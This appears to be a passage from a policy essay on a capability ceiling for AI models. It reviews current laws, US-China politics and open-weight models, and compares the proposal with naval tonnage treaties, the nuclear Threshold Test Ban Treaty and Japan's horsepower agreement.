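No current law limits how capable a model may be. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing a way to enforce such a limit. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer may exceed 10^25 FLOP if it meets these requirements. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Aguirre criticizes the act as weak against American companies, and for exempting military AI and not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. The act also regulates what companies sell in Europe much more firmly than what they build elsewhere.

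California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The duty to report on internal use makes SB 53 more relevant to a ceiling than most laws, though a summary written by the company is weak evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny relative to Anthropic's revenue.

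New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Decoder groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as a transparency law. All three laws aim to make developers disclose what they are doing, and none sets a capability level at which developers must stop.

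The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord sets no limit on capability, and nobody can enforce it in court. A later law could build on it, because six companies have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their work.

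Anthropic's June framework went further than any of these. It proposed a risk report at least every six months, an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, penalties for false statements and a federal power to block risky models. The state laws lack that power, and a common ceiling would depend on it.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, reasoning that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Associated Press reported later that month that he had not changed his mind (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). Democrats take over Congress in January (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Anthropic*, 2026), which improves the prospects for hearings and bills. But the president can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override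 him.

The bill closest to a ceiling comes from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who want to outlaw superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Casar responded to Part 2 by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". This limit would be above human level, like OpenAI's, but it would be law. It would be difficult to turn "too powerful for humans to control" into a standard that an inspector can test and a court can apply. Because present models have uneven abilities, this would be no easier than defining human level.

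China's response to Amodei was hostile. Alberto reports that it called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. The complaint has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China while seeking an agreement with it. To Beijing, that looks like an offer to slow down together while China is behind. Amodei answers that the United States must not let an authoritarian state overtake it during a slowdown, and that any agreement has to account for the possibility of secret non-compliance.

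The governments have nevertheless started to talk. In September they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Reporting incidents does not commit either side to limit anything. A common ceiling might appeal more to China than a common slowdown, because it would let China catch up and then hold both countries at the same point, and it would appeal less to Washington for the same reason. Aguirre argues that both governments should want the limit for their own sake, since neither would control a superintelligence it had won the race to build, but this argument persuades only a government that shares his view of the danger.

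### Open-weight and foreign models

If American companies froze their models at a common ceiling today, open-weight developers improving at their present rate would close their four-month gap by spring. A few months later, a customer could download a model that no American company was allowed to build. Catching up might take longer if Chinese developers slowed down without new American work to learn from.

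Regulators also cannot recall a published model. They can order a company to switch off a model it runs on its own servers, but copies of an open-weight model stay on thousands of other people's computers. Aguirre would therefore give open-weight models no exemption and assume that someone will remove any removable safeguard. The check has to come before publication, either in the country where the developer works or through the chips it trains on.

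A national law would still have some force. Aguirre's limits apply to whoever creates or hosts a model, not to the end user, and most businesses rent computing from large cloud companies that a government can regulate. If those companies could not host models above the ceiling, a bank or a hospital would have little access to them, though a hobbyist or a foreign rival still would. This would protect capped developers from losing most of their domestic customers to an illegal product. It would not protect their sales in countries without the rule, and a domestic bank would worry about attackers using the stronger models.

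Any workable ceiling therefore needs either China's participation or enough control over chips to work without it. Controlling chips becomes harder each year. Aguirre expects caps to weaken as hardware gets cheaper, because smaller and more ordinary machines will be able to do the restricted work.

### Who would gain and who would lose

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulator to suit itself. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a body that would test and approve models before release, which he attributed to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that waiting for approval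 would badly slow American companies and that China would win. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly argues in Freedom Bunker that only the big laboratories can afford large legal teams, so regulation aimed at them lets them write the rules and shut out competitors.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which profits from start-ups, shares the fear. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, argue that large incumbents will control the market if start-ups cannot compete. The firm still supports a national transparency standard, so it objects only to some kinds of rule.

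Supporters of regulation can reply that the rules could exempt small companies. Anthropic's June proposal applied only above 10^25 FLOP and a minimum revenue, according to The Decoder, and most start-ups are far below both. A ceiling also binds the leading companies first and lets others catch up, so it would be odd for a leader to want one only to protect its position. The objection still has some force, because a newcomer usually takes customers from an established company by offering a better product, and under a ceiling it could compete only on price, speed and reliability. The largest companies, with the most computers and the best-known brands, would be well placed to compete on those terms. Rules that require expensive paperwork carry a greater risk of regulatory capture than a simple numerical limit.

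Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. An agency that could stop any training run would have great power over some of the world's most valuable companies, and could favour its friends or the government's. Amodei's principles require clear procedures for blocking a model, which would give companies a basis for appeal. Aguirre admits that his scheme resembles nationalising computation, but argues that governments might otherwise merge with the AI companies, which he thinks would be far worse. He would also give the governor access only to usage data, and permission could require signatures from several governors, so that no single official could switch a system off.

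A rule based on a fixed number such as 10^27 leaves officials little room for favouritism, but the number tracks capability poorly. A test such as "unacceptable risk" can track the real danger but gives officials wide discretion. A ceiling at human level would start out closer to this kind of test, since someone has to decide which humans and which tasks count.

Lost benefits are the hardest drawback to dismiss. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Aguirre's Keep The Future Human argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" if AI stayed below superintelligence, because narrow systems could still be superhuman at tasks such as modelling proteins and doctors could do far more with better tools. Aguirre accepts that cures would come later and that this is a real loss. He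 argues that the world can build stronger AI once it knows how to do so safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit.

"Almost everyone" is an overstatement, since about 60 million people die each year, though stronger AI could save only some of them. How many more people would die because of a per-instance ceiling depends on how well many limited instances can replace one strong one at research. The ceiling would probably slow medicine less than mathematics, because much medical research consists of trials that take years however clever the researchers are. It would also slow medicine less than a full pause would, because developers could still put millions of expert-level instances to work on it.

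## Historical cases: limits on each unit that rivals accepted

Rivals in other fields have accepted limits similar to a per-instance ceiling, which capped each unit but left some freedom over the number of units. Between the world wars, naval powers capped the size of each warship. The United States and the Soviet Union capped the explosive yield of each underground nuclear test, and Japanese carmakers capped the power they advertised for each car.

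| | Warships | Nuclear tests | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each unit | 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns for a battleship; 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for a cruiser | 150 kilotons | 280 metric horsepower |
| Who accepted it | Five naval powers | Two governments | About six companies |
| How a rival could spot a breach | Watching shipyards and estimating size | Recording the tremor | Buying a car and testing it |
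| How long it lasted | 1922 to 1936, then a looser version until 1939 | Both sides observed it from 1976; it became binding in 1990 | About 1989 to 2004 |

### Warships

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the first naval treaty in Washington in February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) required them to abandon their building programmes and allowed new battleships only as replacements for old ones, each limited to 35,000 tons and guns of no more than 16 inches.

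The treaty also limited each country's total, which a per-instance ceiling would not do. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, gives the totals as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. At 35,000 tons a ship, Britain could eventually have 15 new battleships and Japan nine. The countries also agreed to a ten-year break from building. After that, they could replace a battleship once it was 20 years old. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a limit on his own navy because the Americans would have to shrink theirs.

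The negotiators had to fit these limits around existing ships. They agreed to scrap more old ships, and in exchange Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the Americans finished two that were over 90% complete. Britain had no battleships under construction, so it got permission to build two. Talks on a capability ceiling would probably involve similar bargaining, because a developer with a nearly finished model above the proposed limit would want to keep it, and its rivals would want something in return.

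Cruisers, the smaller warships that protected trade, are a closer match for AI instances because the 1922 treaty limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. So competition shifted from battleships to cruisers. The first American cruisers designed under the cap, begun in 1926, each carried ten 8-inch guns and displaced about 9,100 tons.

Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. But the 10,000-ton cap had become the standard size, and 70 ships of that size would have weighed 700,000 tons, a third more than Britain's whole battleship allowance. Britain wanted many cheap ships and could not afford these, so it asked for a lower cap on each cruiser at conferences in 1927 and 1930. A ceiling set at the level of the best human expert could similarly hurt a developer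 that would be content to sell professional-level instances, if customers came to treat the maximum as the normal product.

The 1930 London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in battleship building through 1936. It also capped the total cruiser tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan. Negotiators had left the number of cruisers unlimited for only eight years before adding this cap.

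Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, mainly because it objected to having a smaller total than Britain and the United States. Before the treaty expired at the end of 1936, Britain, the United States and France signed a second London treaty, which dropped the limits on totals and kept the limits on each ship. The second London treaty was the naval agreement most like a per-instance ceiling, and its members had to loosen it almost immediately.

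The 1936 treaty lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, but only if all the Washington signatories accepted it. Japan did not, so the limit went back up to 16 inches in 1937. Britain had already begun its *King George V* battleships with 14-inch guns to comply with the lower limit, and kept them. The Americans, who had started later, switched to 16-inch guns.

A separate "escalator" clause let members exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so. In early 1938 members asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to answer. They invoked the clause in March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Japan had started the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns, in November 1937, and hid her behind screens. The members therefore reacted within five months, on suspicion alone, but they did not know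 the ship's size, and their new limit was at least 15,000 tons too low to match her.

In one respect, the naval clause was better designed than the similar exception in OpenAI's safety framework. Members had to consult each other before departing from the limits, and they set a new limit together, so one suspicious ship did not end the agreement.

Members could also go somewhat over the limits. Italy's *Zara* cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. Rivals could count ships and estimate their weight from their length and width, but the treaties provided for no inspectors to weigh them. The definition of weight mattered too, because the treaties excluded fuel. The American battleship *North Carolina*, which entered service in 1941 after the war had ended the treaties, weighed about 36,600 tons by that definition and 44,800 fully loaded. Developers would likewise argue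 over whether to test an instance with a basic scaffold or with the best one available.

### Nuclear tests

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground tests of nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a participant's recollection, negotiators wrote the treaty in about three weeks and printed it with a blank space for the limit. The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built the weapons wanted permission for a few much larger tests, some above a megaton. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then agreed on the limit in Moscow.

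The two sides could fill in the blank because they already knew what it measured, and a kiloton is the same unit in Nevada as in Kazakhstan. AI developers who left a blank for "human level" would have no agreed unit to fill it with.

Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, though each announced in 1976 that it would keep to 150 kilotons in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They delayed partly because neither could measure the other's tests accurately. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, and instruments thousands of miles away can measure its magnitude as they would an earthquake's. But the same explosion produces a larger magnitude in some kinds of rock than in others.

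This caused trouble because the Americans had learned to convert magnitude into yield mainly from their own tests in Nevada, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the main Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan. By a common approximation, magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. If the rock in Kazakhstan adds 0.3 to the magnitude, the yield is overestimated by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like an illegal one of 377. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Many seismologists disagreed, arguing that the government had not corrected enough for the difference in rock.

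The treaty's original protocol provided for each side to give the other data about its test sites, which would have helped to correct the estimates. But the two sides were to exchange that data when they ratified, and the Americans did not want to ratify a treaty they could not verify, so they did not get the data. An AI agreement could get stuck in the same way if companies promised inspectors access only after every company had joined.

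Random error also remained after any correction for rock. In the 1980s, American officials put the uncertainty of seismic estimates at about a factor of two, and expected a method that places instruments near the explosion to be accurate within a factor of about 1.3. The table assumes that 95% of estimates fall within the stated factor of the true yield, that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that a government makes an accusation when its estimate is above 225 kilotons.

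| Accuracy of the estimate | Chance of accusing a country that tests at 150 kilotons | Chance of missing a test at 300 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 13% | 21% |
| Within a factor of 1.3 | 0.1% | 2% |

With the poorer method, a country that made 15 legal tests a year at the limit would face at least one false accusation in almost nine years out of ten. The two governments had also expected some error of their own, because weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so they recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about them. A capability ceiling would need a similar allowance, because a developer cannot know exactly how capable a model will be before training it.

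METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was uncertain by a little more than a factor of two in each direction, so a good measurement of an AI agent's time horizon is about as precise as a seismic estimate was during the dispute. But seismologists were measuring a fixed quantity, and could improve their estimates of old explosions as they learned more about the rock. A model's time horizon can rise after the test if someone gives it a better scaffold.

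The governments solved the problem by letting each other's scientists measure explosions at close range. Negotiations on verification began in November 1987. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of these joint experiments for the treaty's ratification. The new method timed how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. New protocols followed in June 1990, and the treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. The Arms Control Association lists shock wave measurements, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections as the three kinds of check under the final version. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so it never tested under the new rules.

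Even so, both governments appear to have kept roughly to the limit for 14 years before it became binding. They did not give up very much by doing so. According to the summary in PNND's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the treaty required them to keep the number of tests to a minimum. It gave no figure, and they carried out hundreds more. They could also build weapons more powerful than any they were allowed to test. The American W88 warhead, which entered service around 1990, has an estimated yield of about three times the limit, and its designers relied on calculation and tests at reduced yield. A developer under a ceiling could likewise use capped models to learn how to build a stronger one, and would then need less time to exceed the ceiling.

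The negotiators also had to address the combined yield of many small explosions. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* explains that the two governments needed a companion agreement for peaceful explosions because a nuclear explosive for digging canals or releasing gas uses the same technology as a weapon. They signed it in 1976. It caps each explosion at 150 kilotons and allows a group to exceed that in total only if the other side can identify every explosion in the group and determine its yield. No group's total may exceed 1.5 megatons, ten times the limit for a single explosion.

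A rule for AI could borrow this approach. Ten copies working on a project would count as ten instances if the developer's logs let an inspector separate what each copy did. Otherwise they would count as one, so copies that shared memory continuously would have to meet the single-instance limit together. Developers would have a reason to keep each copy's work separate and easy to inspect, which safety researchers also want from a collective. Inspectors would still need a way to judge whether the ten contributions were independent. That would be much harder than telling apart the yields of ten explosions if the copies read each other's notes.

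### Japanese cars

Japanese carmakers had limited themselves before. The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008) calls the practice *jishu-kisei*, or "mutual self-restraint". In the 1970s, when the police and government worried about street gangs, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association suggested fitting new cars with a device that cut off fuel at 180 kilometres an hour.

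In 1988, road deaths passed 10,000 a year, and the association asked carmakers to limit engines to about 280 metric horsepower, according to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*. That matched the power of Nissan's new Fairlady Z, so this limit too fitted an existing product. In 2004 the American magazine *Car and Driver*, quoted in The Autopian's *Electric Family Cars Are Becoming Too Powerful*, wrote that the main aim was to avoid a horsepower war in a country whose top speed limit was 62 miles an hour. Engineering Community's newsletter *15 Years at 276 HP* also cites fear of stricter regulation. That is plausible, since official concern had led to the earlier speed limiter, but a newsletter written decades later is weak evidence of what executives were thinking.

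No treaty or law enforced the limit, and in practice it restricted advertised power more than actual power. The 280 metric horsepower that carmakers advertised equals 276 in the units American magazines use. Jalopnik's *I Took My Nissan Skyline GT-R To A Dyno* reports that a 1989 model with an official 276 horsepower produced 281 at the wheels. Because some power is lost between the engine and the wheels, the writer estimated about 320 at the engine, 16% above the official figure. This was one used car with a replacement exhaust, though the dealer who sold it said that unmodified cars usually gave the same result. Mitsubishi advertised one model at 320 horsepower in the United States and 276 in Japan, with the same engine.

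Rivals could therefore see that others were cheating and let it continue. Advertised figures were convenient to cap because the companies had been competing over them, and each could build a faster car without forcing the others to advertise a higher figure. They also competed on technology that the limit did not cover. Car Throttle's *60s American Muscle And 90s JDM Legends Have More In Common* mentions all-wheel drive, rear-wheel steering and systems that control how a car turns.

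AI developers could do something similar by publishing test scores just below the ceiling and selling a stronger model. But car buyers rarely use the last 40 horsepower, while a software company would notice within days if an AI agent finished longer projects than its published score implied. Customers would switch to that model, and other developers would have to exceed the ceiling and understate their scores too.

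The agreement survived when Subaru openly sold a limited edition with 296 horsepower, as Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* notes, and the rest of the industry kept advertising 276. By the early 2000s, though, European and American companies were selling much more powerful cars against Japan's best. In July 2004 Itaru Koeda, the association's former chairman, told the press that the association had found no link between speed and road deaths, and called for an end to the limit. On 7 October, Honda (2004) launched a Legend saloon with 300 metric horsepower. It expected to sell only 500 a month in Japan, but other carmakers soon raised their horsepower figures too.

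The industry's safety argument had collapsed before Honda exceeded the limit, so it was hard to accuse the company of recklessness. If AI developers adopted a ceiling because they feared stronger models, several years without an accident could weaken support for it in the same way, even if the ceiling had prevented accidents.

### How far the cases apply to AI instances

Outsiders can examine a shipyard, the tremor from a nuclear test or a car in a showroom. Copying an AI model takes minutes and leaves nothing similar for them to examine. Training a frontier model is more visible because it needs a large data centre, but rivals can learn from the building only how much computing power a company has. The nearest equivalent to the measuring cable placed beside a bomb in a nuclear test would be an evaluator inside the company or, as Aguirre proposes, hardware that reports what the chips are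 doing. Washington and Moscow took 14 years to accept instruments at each other's test sites, and a test site holds fewer commercial secrets than an AI company.

If a ceiling held, developers would compete on the number of instances, their speed and the software that coordinates them. In the cruiser race, rivals quickly shifted their effort to what the treaty left unlimited, even though cruisers took years to build. A developer that already has the chips can double its number of copies the same day, which would worry anyone who fears a patchwork AGI. The naval powers eventually limited the number of cruisers, and the agreement on peaceful nuclear explosions limited the total yield of group explosions from the start. A developer considering a per-instance ceiling would therefore have good reason to expect a cap on copies to follow, and might refuse the ceiling for that reason.

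The three limits also differed in how much they burdened the parties over time. Weapons designers found ways around the test limit, and carmakers could sell more power than they advertised. Japan left the naval treaties over a limit on total tonnage that it had come to resent, and the horsepower limit ended after foreign rivals had pulled ahead. A ceiling on AI would be more like the naval and horsepower limits, because its burden would also keep growing. In all three cases, though, the parties could count on an old unit staying useful. A 35,000-ton battleship was still a capable warship after ten years, but an AI model held at one level for ten years might be competing with models that no customer would willingly give up.

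Navies also had more time to respond to a rival than AI developers would. The *Yamato* and the *North Carolina* each took about four years from the start of construction to entering service, so a navy that learned of a rival's ship within five months still had more than three years to respond. A developer that learned of a rival's training run after five months might find that the model was already finished and being used to develop its successor.
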